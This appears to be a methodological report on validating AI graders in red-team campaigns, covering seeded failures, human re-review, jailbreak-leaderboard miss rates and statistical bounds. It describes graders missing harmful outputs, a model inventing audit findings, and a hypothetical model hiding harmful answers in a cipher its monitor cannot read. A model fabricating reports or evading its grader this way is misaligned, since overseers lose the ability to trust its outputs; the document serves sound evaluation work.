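People get worse at spotting failures when they rarely see them, so seeds for human graders need to be mixed into their normal work. A language model that grades each output in a separate call doesn't have this problem, so its recall would be the same if evaluators ran all the seeds in one batch of calls with the same model, prompt and settings. Sending seeds through the live system is still useful because it tests the software around the model.

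The software may cut off a long output before the grader reaches the harmful part, as Gao's could have. Evaluators can check for this by including long seeds with the harm near the end.

A failure can also be missed when the software can't read the grader's answer. *ACEA* (2026), a system that pits an attacking AI against a defending one, gives such answers "conservative default scores" so that the test can continue. If the default means little or no harm, a real failure would be recorded as harmless. Evaluators will see this miss if they count the verdict in the final record, but they may not if they read the grader's raw answer instead.

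Verdicts can also fail to reach the final scores. On the day Wu switched the program from observing to affecting quality scores, the software added its verdicts to the list of problems after it had already prepared the scoring prompt. The reports listed the verdicts as affecting the scores, but the scores didn't change. Wu's system had previously run 67 checks that did nothing for months because each executed an empty string. A seed that enters at the start of the process and has to appear in the final count would expose both faults.

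Language-model graders can give different verdicts on the same input. In *From Prose to Properties*, one grader caught 307 of 484 planted faults. Over five runs it gave the same verdict on only 396 of 504 items, and the number of faults it caught varied by up to 14 between runs. Evaluators should therefore grade each seed as many times as they grade each real output. If they regrade missed seeds but not real outputs, they will measure the recall of a procedure that the campaign didn't use.

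The software that makes the seeds can fail too. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, had language models write false answers in Turkish to see whether other models could tell them from true ones. One grader chose the true answer 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The difference remained when Ballı increased the sample from 50 to 500. But the software had limited the false answers to five tokens, a limit intended for one-word verdicts, so many had been cut to a few words. The difference disappeared once Ballı fixed the limit.

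Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers, as no statistical check had revealed it. The paper recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each generation method before calculating anything. When a program makes each seed by editing an original, evaluators can also compare the two automatically. In Ballı's test of 50 sentences in which a program was supposed to change a number, this comparison found all 20 that the program had left unchanged.

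### Grading in batches

When a grader judges several outputs in one call, its verdict on each can depend on the others. Teams may grade this way to save money, but they then have to place seeds in batches of the usual size.

Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. They scored the results for 60 papers:

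| Test | Papers | Errors planted | Errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One paper at a time | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| One batch of 7 and one of 3 | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Six batches of 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

The model's answer to the last test didn't mention any difficulty. It was a neat table of errors with page numbers, but many of the errors were invented, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers. Some of the planted errors were absurd phrases, and the model seems to have produced more in the same style.

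Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to larger batches. I doubt this because the model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven and almost none in the batches of eight, and one extra paper seems unlikely to make that much difference. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have silently failed to do so. The study, a single run of one model, shows that detection can collapse without warning, but not that batch size caused the collapse. Evaluators who grade in batches can check whether batching lowers detection by grading the same seeds separately and in batches, with the full text in the prompt both times.

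When a grader can invent findings, a seed should count as caught only if the grader identifies the right output and the right problem. Parekh and colleagues suggest searching the source for the text the grader claims to have found. Wu's program does this automatically and discards any evidence that doesn't appear word for word in the output.

Planted errors also differ in how hard they are to find. In the first two tests, the model found 75% of the absurd phrases but only 50% of the spelling mistakes and 50% of the claims whose meaning the researchers had reversed. There were only 12 errors of each kind, so the difference could be chance. The phrase "dolphin choir" accounted for 37 of the 60 absurd phrases in the scored papers. Repeated seeds aren't independent evidence, because a grader that catches one will probably catch the others.

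### How many seeds?

If a grader's recall is r and its verdicts on the seeds are independent, it flags all S seeds with probability r^S. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest recall that remains plausible after S seeds and no miss:

r = 0.05^(1/S) ≈ 1 − 3/S

The rule of three applies again, with missed seeds in place of failures. If the grader misses no seeds, it takes 29 seeds to show with 95% confidence that recall is above 0.90, 59 to show that it is above 0.95, and 299 to show that it is above 0.99. The table also gives the numbers needed when the grader misses one or two.

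| Recall above | Seeds needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Good graders often fail the smallest test, which requires flagging all 29 seeds. A grader with a true recall of 0.95 passes only 23% of the time, and one with a recall of 0.99 passes 75% of the time. With 46 seeds and one miss allowed, the grader with 0.99 recall passes 92% of the time. Evaluators should choose the number of seeds and the permitted misses in advance, because adding seeds until the result looks good enough invalidates the 95% confidence level.

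Going from 29 seeds to 299 barely changes the final result. For 3,000 clean attempts, the upper bound is 0.11% with a recall of 0.90 and 0.10% with a recall of 0.99. Extra seeds are usually more useful for measuring recall on each type of attack. A team with ten types could use 29 seeds for each, and if the grader flagged all 290, recall would be above 0.90 for each type taken separately. With 290 seeds of a single type, the team would know almost nothing about recall on the other nine.

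### Seeds that shaped the grader

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, has 21 language-model graders that look for problems such as unsafe advice to students or excessive praise. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced the graders' false alarms. It loosened criteria, chose a different model for some graders, and had some graders judge each output up to five times, flagging it only if every judgement was a fail. To check that the graders still caught serious problems, the team assembled 570 invented "egregious" failures, between 12 and 79 for each grader. People reviewed them all and dropped the borderline ones.

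After the changes, the 21 graders flagged all 570. The lower bound of the exact 95% interval for recall on such cases is 73.5% for the grader with 12 seeds and 95.4% for the one with 79. The formula above gives 78% and 96% because it allows for error in only one direction. Rohlfs and colleagues say that this result isn't an estimate of recall over real failures.

Recall on the seeds stayed at 100%, but the seeds were deliberately obvious, and the new rule for repeated judgements could still have reduced recall on subtle failures. If a grader fails an output 80% of the time, and the judgements are independent, five out of five will be fails only 33% of the time. The rule doesn't affect detection of an obvious failure that gets a fail every time. Some evidence points against a large loss, since the number of confirmed problems that the graders flagged in a separate set of 2,482 cases rose from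 24 to 43. However, the team checked the flags from before and after the change in different ways.

The team also used the 570 cases to choose the graders' settings. Graders for the most serious problems had to flag all their seeds before the company would use them. One of the other graders at first caught 73% of its seeds, and the team revised it until it caught all of them. A score of 100% is less informative when evaluators have rejected every version that scored lower. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a grader, each with a true recall of 0.90, on the same 29 seeds. Each version has a 5% chance of flagging all 29, but if their verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one does is 62%.

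The remedy is to set some seeds aside before adjusting the grader. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) did this in a study of AI-written clinical notes with planted omissions and additions, keeping 151 pairs of flawed and correct notes out of grader optimisation from the start. On these reserved notes, one method of checking each fact caught about a fifth of the planted flaws, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

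Evaluators also have to repeat the test whenever the grader changes, including when someone else changes it. After an update to its underlying model, one of MagicSchool's graders went from judging 97% of outputs accurate to judging 11% accurate in a day. The company noticed because the number of flags rose sharply. An update that made the grader miss more failures would have reduced the number of flags and looked like an improvement, unless someone had tested the grader on seeded failures.

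### Mislabelled seeds and harmful text

If a share w of the seeds are actually harmless, a grader with recall r and false-alarm rate f will flag

(1 − w) · r + w · f

of them. With a recall of 0.95, a false-alarm rate of 0.02 and one mislabelled seed in 20, the measured recall is 0.90. In a test with 299 seeds and no permitted misses, a single mislabelled one is probably enough to make a perfect grader fail.

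It is fairer to have someone who hasn't seen the grader's verdicts re-read the missed seeds mixed with some flagged ones than to re-read only the missed seeds and remove those that turn out to be harmless. The second method leaves in the mislabelled seeds that the grader flagged, and it gives people who know the verdicts a chance to excuse real misses.

Mislabelling can also make recall look too high. If a language model chose the seeds, they may contain only the failures that such models recognise, and a similar grader will flag most of them. Apollo Research warned about this circularity, which is the reason for having people confirm the seeds.

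Seeds for a red-team campaign may contain instructions for causing serious harm, so evaluators have to control who can see them. Rohlfs and colleagues kept theirs in restricted research storage, didn't use them as training data and didn't publish them. They wrote the cases about self-harm, abuse and domestic violence by hand, with help from an open model called WizardLM, because commercial models refused to produce realistic ones.

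Commercial models may also refuse to grade such text. Evaluators should record a refusal as a separate result and check how the campaign's software counts it. Copies of each seed also remain in logs, dashboards and possibly the grader supplier's records. Evaluators can identify which copies to delete from the same list they use to remove seeds from the results.

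## Human re-review of outputs judged safe, 2025 to 2026

Re-review can find failures unlike any collected as seeds, but a campaign usually leaves far more passed outputs than anyone can read. The estimated recall can change by a factor of three depending on which outputs people read and how they calculate recall from the results.

### Weighting the sample

Suppose a campaign produced 10,000 outputs and the grader flagged 1,000 of them. People read 200 randomly chosen outputs from each group and find 190 failures among the flagged outputs and 60 among the passed ones.

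Calculating recall directly from those 400 outputs gives 190 / (190 + 60), or 0.76. But the readers saw one in 5 of the flagged outputs and only one in 45 of the passed ones, so Begg and Greenes's correction multiplies the two counts by 5 and 45:

Flagged failures ≈ 190 · 5 = 950

Missed failures ≈ 60 · 45 = 2,700

Recall ≈ 950 / (950 + 2,700) = 0.26

The grader misses about three quarters of the failures by the weighted estimate, and one quarter by the unweighted one. Chance can't explain the gap, because the 95% interval for the weighted share of failures caught is about 0.23 to 0.31. The unweighted estimate would be right if the grader had flagged half of all outputs, as it did in the sample.

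Reading 200 outputs from each group was still sensible, because a random 400 from the whole campaign would have included only about 40 flagged outputs. Statisticians call the groups strata and the method stratified sampling. The elusion test in legal document review is the simplest case, with the discard pile as a stratum.

### Dividing the reading budget

Evaluators can also divide the outputs judged safe into strata by grader score, attack type and harm topic. Outputs that scored just below the threshold for a flag are more likely to be failures than those with the lowest scores. Miss rates can also vary by attack type. In Bin Safi's tests, Llama 3.3 70B missed compliant replies to fiction requests far more often than compliant replies to past-tense requests. Three score bands, ten attacks and five topics would make 150 strata, and 600 readings would allow only four per stratum, so most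 teams would have to merge some.

Let stratum h contain N_h passed outputs, of which people read m_h at random and find x_h failures. The estimate of missed failures is the sum over all strata of

N_h · x_h / m_h

If p_h is the share of failures in stratum h, the variance of that estimate is approximately the sum of

N_h² · p_h · (1 − p_h) / m_h

One more reading in a stratum reduces its term by about N_h² · p_h · (1 − p_h) / m_h². The budget is best divided when this saving is the same in every stratum, since otherwise moving a reading from one stratum to another would help. Taking the square root gives the rule, known as Neyman allocation: make m_h proportional to

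N_h · √(p_h · (1 − p_h))

The rule needs a guess at each p_h, which can come from a small first round of reading. In this invented example, the grader passed 90,000 outputs and people can read 600:

| Grader's score | Outputs | Guessed share of failures | Expected failures | Readings in proportion to size | Readings under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just below the flag threshold | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 33 | 153 |
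| Middle | 25,000 | 1% | 250 | 167 | 254 |
| Lowest | 60,000 | 0.1% | 60 | 400 | 193 |

Under the rule, the readers should find about 18 failures instead of 5. The estimate of 810 missed failures would have a margin of error of about 470, compared with 660 for the proportional split. A proportional split would need nearly 1,200 readings to reach the smaller margin.

The advantage reverses if the readers find no failures. The chance of finding none depends on the sum of m_h · p_h, so the largest number of failures they could plausibly have missed depends on the band where they read the smallest share of outputs. Under the rule, each reading in the lowest band stands for about 311 outputs, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 · 311, or about 930 failures. That is 1.0% of the passed outputs, compared with 0.5% under the proportional split. A team that expects to find no failures should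 therefore read in proportion to size, unless it is willing to assume that failures are rarer among low-scoring outputs.

That assumption can fail. Of the compliant replies that Llama 3.1 8B missed, it labelled a quarter as refusals, the label that looks safest. The estimate leaves out all failures in a stratum that nobody reads.

### FAR.AI's check of its own grader

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested how well leading models resist jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber requests. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, it also had people check 600 attempts.

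Its grader uses three prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to score how far the response complies, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contains. The grader flags a response only if the first two scores each reach 0.75 and the third reaches 0.5, so it misses a harmful response if any one score is too low.

FAR.AI sampled the 600 attempts from four models in two ways. Jailbreaks had often succeeded against Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in early runs, so FAR.AI drew 400 responses from those two models, balanced between those the grader had flagged and those it had passed, and spread over the five harm topics. They had rarely succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so FAR.AI drew 100 responses from each at random. Five members of its red team, who were not specialists in the topics, labelled the responses. They counted a response as a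 jailbreak only if it was specific, actionable and relevant to the original goal.

| Topic | Jailbreaks people found | Missed by the grader | Miss rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | 60 | 20 | 33.3% | 22.7–45.9% |
| Explosives | 52 | 14 | 26.9% | 16.8–40.3% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 48 | 11 | 22.9% | 13.3–36.5% |
| Chemical | 42 | 8 | 19.0% | 10.0–33.3% |
| Cyber | 44 | 5 | 11.4% | 5.0–24.0% |
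| All | 246 | 58 | 23.6% | 18.7–29.3% |

The grader wrongly flagged 8 of the 354 harmless responses. The checklists may account for some of the misses. FAR.AI compiled them from answers that a jailbroken DeepSeek model gave to the same requests, so a harmful answer that used a different approach could score low.

#### The missing weights

The figures in the table are unweighted. The appendix gives raw counts, with intervals calculated as if the 246 jailbreaks were an ordinary random sample. But all 246 came from Grok and Gemini, whose responses FAR.AI had balanced by the grader's verdict.

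The appendix's counts are enough to see how much this matters. Among the 400 Grok and Gemini responses, the grader had flagged 194, of which 188 were jailbreaks, and had passed 206, of which 58 were jailbreaks. The elusion rate in this sample was therefore 28%. The true miss rate depends on how often the grader flagged these models' responses before FAR.AI balanced them, which isn't in the validation tables:

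| Share of responses that the grader flagged | Weighted miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 48.5%, as in the sample | 24% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 10% | 72% |

The calculation assumes that the elusion rate in the sample holds for all the responses the grader passed. Even then, the miss rate of 23.6% is right only if the early attacks succeeded about half the time. If they succeeded less often, it is too low. The problem is larger in biology, because half of the passed responses that people read were jailbreaks.

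The 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were sampled at random, so they need no weights. People labeled none of them as jailbreaks in the final labels, which puts an upper bound of about 3% on each model's failure rate in the early runs. These responses also raise the grader's agreement with people, because nearly all were easy to judge. Agreement was 89.0% on all 600 responses and 84.0% on the 400 from Grok and Gemini.

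### What misses do to a 75% threshold

The leaderboard reports "universal" jailbreaks, meaning those that work on at least 75% of a topic's requests (54 of 72) for a given model. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as working on a request when the grader flags the response, and doesn't adjust the count for responses the grader wrongly judges safe.

If the grader misses a third of successes in biology, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would get 48 flags on average. To average 54 flags, the threshold, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of 112% in biology, 103% in explosives and 85% in cyber. If the misses are independent, a biology jailbreak that always worked would still reach the threshold by chance about 8% of the time.

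This affects FAR.AI's results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer, and found none that was universal against either model on any topic. With a perfect grader, finding no universal jailbreak among the 1,000 random combinations gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share that are universal. If the grader recognises only 8% of the perfect biology jailbreaks, the bound for biology is about 4%. FAR.AI also estimates that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for either model on any one topic. At the same 8% recognition rate, the figure for biology would fall to roughly $1,100.

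The cyber result is much more robust. With a grader that misses 11.4% of failures, a jailbreak that worked on every cyber request would almost certainly count as universal. One that worked on 80% of requests would count as universal about 25% of the time, compared with nearly 90% under a perfect grader.

Assuming that the grader misses each harmful response independently is probably too pessimistic for some jailbreaks. Random search found universal explosives jailbreaks for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would be very unlikely if the grader missed 27% of every jailbreak's successes. The grader probably catches nearly all the successes of some jailbreaks and far fewer of others. If so, a clean result is the weakest evidence that a model resists the jailbreaks whose harmful responses the grader tends to judge safe.

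Random search also found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini, so the biology result doesn't distinguish the strongest models from the weakest. The search may have found none mainly because the providers' filters are good, rather than because the grader missed successful jailbreaks. When FAR.AI sent the biology requests without any jailbreak, all four providers blocked more than 80% of them before the model answered.

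FAR.AI acknowledges that its testing may have produced more jailbreaks than it counted, but argues that this doesn't affect the comparison between models because miss rates were similar across them. The measured rates were 24.7% for Gemini and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. There is no miss rate for any Claude or GPT model, because people found no jailbreaks in those samples, and neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was in the labelled set. The ranking is still very likely right, though the counts of zero for those two models are less certain. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini, and the expert's set added hundreds more, so the grader would have to be far worse on the other two models' responses to change the ranking.

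These zeros also count only universal jailbreaks, and finding none is a weaker result than finding no harmful responses. In FAR.AI's baseline test, which used no jailbreak, the grader flagged GPT-5.6 Sol on one of 36 technical cyber requests in at least one of ten tries.

### Defects a grader noticed and could not record

Zhang and colleagues had people read whole conversations with their food-ordering agent, without sampling. In one batch, the readers found 9 patterns (faults that recurred across conversations), and the automatic system had caught 2 of them, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). In the batch of 100 conversations already described, the system caught none of the 23 defects.

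These two results may measure different parts of the system. Judging by the conversation numbers, the smaller batch seems to be part of the larger one, in which the gate failed no conversations. If so, the 2 patterns must have reached a separate log of low scores instead of the gate. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used many difficult scenarios, such as cancellations and complicated dietary needs, and expect the gate to do better on ordinary traffic. They did not weight their figures to correct for this difference.

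The language model attached to the system could score a conversation only on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies, and its notes never reached the gate. Half of the 30 patterns that people eventually confirmed fell outside those three criteria, including losing track of the cart and mishandling allergies. In 114 conversations the model's note described a fault with the cart or with order confirmation, and in 113 of them the model recorded the low score under brand voice. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had stopped responding. It passed all 144 in which the agent responded but the model noted a quality problem.

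Re-reviewers need the whole conversation, including what the agent's tools returned. In one conversation, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A re-reviewer who sees only the last message can't compare the allergy with the cart, and so will miss the same defect the grader missed.

A red-team grader may also detect a harm that its written criteria don't cover and pass the output. If it writes an explanation with each verdict, reviewers can stratify the passed outputs by whether the explanation mentions a concern and read a larger share of those that do. This would have cut Zhang and colleagues' reading by less than half, because the model had written a note on 57% of conversations.

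### When the readers are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also had two people independently label the same 80 conversations, without seeing the automatic scores. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9:

| | Second reader found a defect | Second reader found none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reader found a defect | 8 | 7 |
| First reader found none | 1 | 64 |

The readers agreed on 72 of 80 conversations, or 90%. Most conversations had no defect, however, so two people labelling at random with those totals would have agreed on 74%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the readers covered:

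kappa = (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.61

The two readers' kappa was 0.61, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.83. A kappa of 0.61 usually counts as substantial agreement, but it doesn't show how differently the two readers performed. Zhang and colleagues judged that 7 of the 8 disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed. If every defect in the table is real and the readers miss defects independently, the first reader's recall is 8/9, or 0.89, and the second's is 8/15, or 0.53. Both figures are probably too high, because two people are likely to overlook the same subtle defects.

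After a re-review of 500 passed outputs that finds no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/500 divided by the reader's recall:

| Reader | Recall | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect reader | 1 | 0.60% |
| Zhang and colleagues' first reader | 0.89 | 0.67% |
| Mohl and colleagues' planning assumption | 0.8 | 0.75% |
| Zhang and colleagues' second reader | 0.53 | 1.1% |

Having both people read the same 500 outputs would raise their combined recall to 0.95 and lower the bound to 0.63%. Having each read a different 500 would take the same time and lower it to 0.42%, so double reading is a poor way to tighten a bound. It is useful for measuring the readers only if the sample contains failures they could disagree about. After a clean campaign it probably doesn't, so evaluators would have to mix in known failures.

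Human reviewers also mark some harmless outputs as failures. This matters little for outputs the grader flagged, since most of those are failures, but it matters a great deal for outputs the grader passed. If one passed output in 1,000 is a failure and a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless output in 100 as a failure, a sample of 500 passed outputs will yield, on average, about five false failures and 0.5 real ones.

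FAR.AI's first round of labels overstated how many jailbreaks its grader missed. Those labels gave 74 misses out of 260 jailbreaks, a rate of 28.5%. Reviewers then relabelled every case on which the grader and the first labeller had disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They judged 16 of the 74 apparent misses harmless, including all five from GPT-5.5. Without the relabelling, FAR.AI would have estimated that GPT-5.5 had a failure rate of 5% and that the grader caught none of its failures.

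The second review covered only disagreements, which tends to make the grader's error rate look too low. Correcting a disputed label can only remove an error from the grader's record, while errors on which the grader and the labeller agreed stay hidden. Both had judged 330 responses harmless, and none of these were reviewed again. If 2% of them were actually jailbreaks, the final miss rate would be 26% instead of 23.6%, and if 5% were, it would be 28%. FAR.AI had a second person label 120 of the 600 responses, with a kappa of 0.80, but used those labels only to measure agreement. Including some undisputed responses in the second review would have given an estimate of the hidden errors, and the reviewers would not have known whether a given case was disputed.

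### Smaller re-reviews, and a wrong denominator

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, trained two models to stop endorsing users' false beliefs. Their grader is a program that looks for the false claim in the model's visible answer. Another language model re-reviewed 60 answers that the grader had passed before the training and judged that 25 did endorse the claim. That count includes any mistakes the second model made.

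This grader's elusion rate of 42% is higher than the 30% in the invented example of 10,000 outputs, but its recall is much higher. It flagged 65% of one model's answers and 72% of the other's, and most of those flags were correct. If the 60 answers are typical of what it passed, its recall was about 0.78 on the first model and 0.85 on the second. The invented grader flagged only 10% of its outputs, so most of the failures were among the many outputs it passed.

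Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, tested a defence for models that take spoken requests. To check their language-model grader, people labelled 500 responses without knowing its verdicts:

| | Grader passed | Grader flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People judged safe | 271 | 43 |
| People judged unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The paper reports a false-negative rate of 0.6%, which is the grader's 3 misses divided by all 500 responses. But 314 of those responses were safe, so they could not count as misses. The correct denominator is the 186 unsafe responses, which gives a rate of 1.6%.

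The mistake has little effect here because the grader caught nearly everything. With FAR.AI's counts, the same division would turn a miss rate of 23.6% into 9.7%. The mistake distorts the miss rate most when failures are rare. In a campaign with 1% failures, a grader that never flagged anything would appear to have a miss rate of 1%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that their attack success rates are upper bounds on the true rates, because the grader raised 43 false alarms and missed only 3 failures in the labelled sample. But the grader flagged 45% of the responses in that sample, and only 5.2% of one model's responses to the main set of harmful requests when the defence was in place. If precision and the elusion rate stayed the same at that lower rate, false alarms and misses would be nearly equal in number, and the grader's recall would fall from 0.98 to about 0.80. This calculation is rough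 because it rests on only three misses. For another model, the reported success rate on 520 spoken requests was zero, which is an upper bound on the true rate only if the grader missed no failures.

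## Bounding the failure rate when recall is only estimated

The bound for a clean campaign, 3/(n · r), treats the grader's recall r as a known number. Seeding gives only an estimate of r, which may be too high by chance, so evaluators need a lower limit on recall as well as an upper limit on the rate of confirmed flags.

### An upper limit divided by a lower limit

Let f be the share of attempts that produce a confirmed flag. That happens when an attempt produces a failure and the grader catches it, so f = θ · r and θ = f / r. Suppose the evaluators have an upper limit f_U and a lower limit r_L. If the true f is no higher than f_U and the true r is no lower than r_L, then

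θ ≤ f_U / r_L

If f_U is too low with probability at most a, and r_L is too high with probability at most b, then the chance that at least one is wrong is at most a + b, whether or not the errors are related. For a 95% bound, the evaluators can therefore choose any a and b that add up to 5%.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that exact binomial limits have the required error rate. The upper limit on a rate is the highest value at which the probability of a count at or below the observed one is at least δ. This limit is below the true rate only when the observed count is in a set of low counts whose total probability, at the true rate, is less than δ. The lower limit on recall works the same way with the direction reversed.

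Take a campaign of 3,000 attempts with no confirmed flags, and a grader that caught 180 of 200 seeds. With 2.5% of error for each limit,

f_U = 1 − 0.025^(1/3000) = 0.123%

r_L = 0.850

θ ≤ 0.123% / 0.850 = 0.145%

r_L is the recall at which a grader would catch 180 or more of 200 seeds only 2.5% of the time. If the evaluators had treated the estimated recall of 0.9 as exact, the bound on the failure rate would have been 0.11%.

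The quotient is conservative because it combines the worst case for both limits. If recall is 0.9, a model that fails in 0.145% of attempts produces a clean campaign only 2% of the time.

An even split of the budget is also not the best one here:

| Error allowed for the flagged rate | Error allowed for recall | Upper limit on flagged rate | Lower limit on recall | Bound on failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
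| 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.123% | 0.850 | 0.145% |
| 4% | 1% | 0.107% | 0.840 | 0.128% |
| 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.100% | 0.818 | 0.123% |

With 200 seeds, shifting much of the error budget from recall to the flagged rate lowers the upper limit on the flagged rate noticeably but lowers r_L only a little. Evaluators have to fix the split before they see the results, because choosing the split that gives the lowest bound afterwards would break the 95% guarantee.

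Adding seeds lowers the bound only modestly. At the same 90% catch rate and with an even split, the bound is 0.180% with 20 seeds, 0.149% with 100, and 0.140% with 1,000. The quotient also works for campaigns that find failures. One confirmed failure in 3,000 attempts raises f_U to 0.186% and the bound with 200 seeds to 0.22%.

### Reading the outputs instead

Suppose the same team ignores the grader's recall, has people read a random 300 of the 3,000 outputs, and finds no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%, about seven times the seeded bound. To reach 0.145% by reading alone, they would have to read about 2,070 outputs, more than two thirds of the 3,000, and find no failures.

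The 1% bound does not depend on the grader's recall, but it rises to 1.25% if the readers notice only 80% of failures. Matching the seeded bound would then take about 2,590 readings.

On these numbers, seeding seems to take much less work. The comparison is fair only if the grader catches real failures at least as often as it catches seeds. The bound requires only this one-sided form of the representativeness assumption, because if real failures are easier to catch than the seeds, the true rate is further below the bound.

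### When the seeds are easier to catch

Suppose the grader catches 90% of seeds but only 30% of the failures that the target model produces. The evaluators still see it catch 180 of 200 seeds, so they still report a bound of 0.145%. But a model that fails at that rate now has a 27% chance of producing a clean campaign, instead of less than 5%. If the evaluators knew that the grader caught only 30% of the model's failures, their 95% bound would be 0.33%.

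Adding seeds of the same kind doesn't help. With 20,000 of them, the evaluators would know the recall on seeds almost exactly, but their bound would fall slightly, moving further from the right answer. The confidence limit on recall accounts only for chance in which seeds the evaluators drew from their pool, not for the difference between the pool and the real failures.

An average recall of 0.3 could mean that every real failure is somewhat subtler than the seeds, or that the grader catches 90% of one third of the failures and none of the rest. The second case can be far worse. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in a cipher on 5% of attempts, and the grader can't read the cipher. The campaign contains about 150 failures and the grader flags none of them, but seeds written in plain English still give a bound of 0.145% on the failure rate.

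Real graders have gaps of this kind. Zhang and colleagues sorted the defects of their food-ordering agent by how much of the conversation a grader would need to see. They rated their grader's detection as medium for faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. They rated it as close to none for faults that depend on the whole conversation, such as the agent staying stuck in its hand-over to staff after the customer has said "nevermind". These are the researchers' own ratings, not measured rates, but seeds made only from single-reply faults would not have revealed this gap.

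A grader's measured recall can depend on which failures are in the test set, even when the grader and the task stay the same. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about 180 invented cities, films and scientists, using six kinds of prompt, and had an automatic grader mark the replies that made unsupported claims. In a sample of 288 replies balanced across models and prompts, the grader caught 120 of 124 such claims, a recall of 0.97. For one mild prompt it caught 7 of 10, or 0.70. In another sample, which Crayton filled with difficult cases, it caught 111 of 169, or 0.66. If a grader flagged no failures in 3,000 attempts, those recalls would give upper bounds on the failure rate of 0.10%, 0.14% and 0.15%. The reference labels came from another language model, so they may contain errors.

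Evaluators who know the types of attack but not their mixture can still bound overall recall. It is a weighted average of the recalls on each type, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. In the earlier example, the grader catches all 29 seeds of each of ten types. If the team allows a 0.25% chance of error for each type, the lower limit on recall is 0.813 for every type, and the bound on the failure rate is 0.123% / 0.813 = 0.151%. This bound holds for any mixture of the ten types, but failures of an eleventh type could make it wrong.

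### Combining seeds with readings

Re-review can catch the eleventh type, provided it is common enough. The simplest way to combine the methods is to count each output that a person read as a full attempt and each unread output as an attempt discounted by recall. If people read m of the n outputs at random, the chance of finding no failure anywhere is

(1 − θ)^m · (1 − θr)^(n − m)

and setting it to 5% gives a bound of about

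θ ≤ 3 / (m + r · (n − m))

This is the result for 3,000 attempts, by the grader's recall on real failures:

| Recall on real failures | Bound with no readings | Bound with 300 clean readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.20% | 0.18% |
| 0.3 | 0.33% | 0.27% |
| 0.06 | 1.7% | 0.65% |
| 0 | None | 1.0% |

The readings make almost no difference if the grader is as good as the seeds suggest, but they keep the bound from rising above 1% if it isn't. A team could report both bounds with 95% joint confidence. For the campaign that caught 180 of 200 seeds, it could state that failures of the seeded kinds occur in at most 0.15% of attempts and failures of any kind in at most 1.2%. Both figures are slightly higher than before because they now share one error budget.

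The readings also check the recall estimated from the seeds. If recall is 0.9 and the failure rate is at its bound of 0.145%, the grader should pass a failure about once in 7,000 attempts, so 300 readings have about a 4% chance of including one. A single missed failure is therefore good evidence that real recall is lower than the seeded estimate. The team should then drop the seeded bound and use the one from the readings, which is 1.6% after one failure in 300.

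Finding no missed failures on re-review is weaker evidence in the other direction. With a recall of 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.3%, re-reviewing 300 outputs from a clean campaign would turn up a missed failure only 47% of the time. A re-review of that size can easily find nothing even when the seeds overstate recall threefold.

If the readers do find failures, they can estimate the total frequency of kinds they haven't yet seen as the share of all readings that contain a kind of failure seen exactly once. If 300 readings contain five kinds of failure, two of which appeared once, the unseen kinds probably make up about 2/300, or 0.7%, of attempts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds on this frequency that remain valid whenever the testers decide to stop. The paper checks the bounds against the true frequency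 of unseen kinds in 1,000 simulated trials, each drawing 3,000 sessions at random from 4,961 coding sessions with known kinds of failure. For red teaming, people have to identify the kinds by reading a random sample, because a kind that the grader never flags would otherwise never enter the count.

### Does a silent grader permit no estimate?

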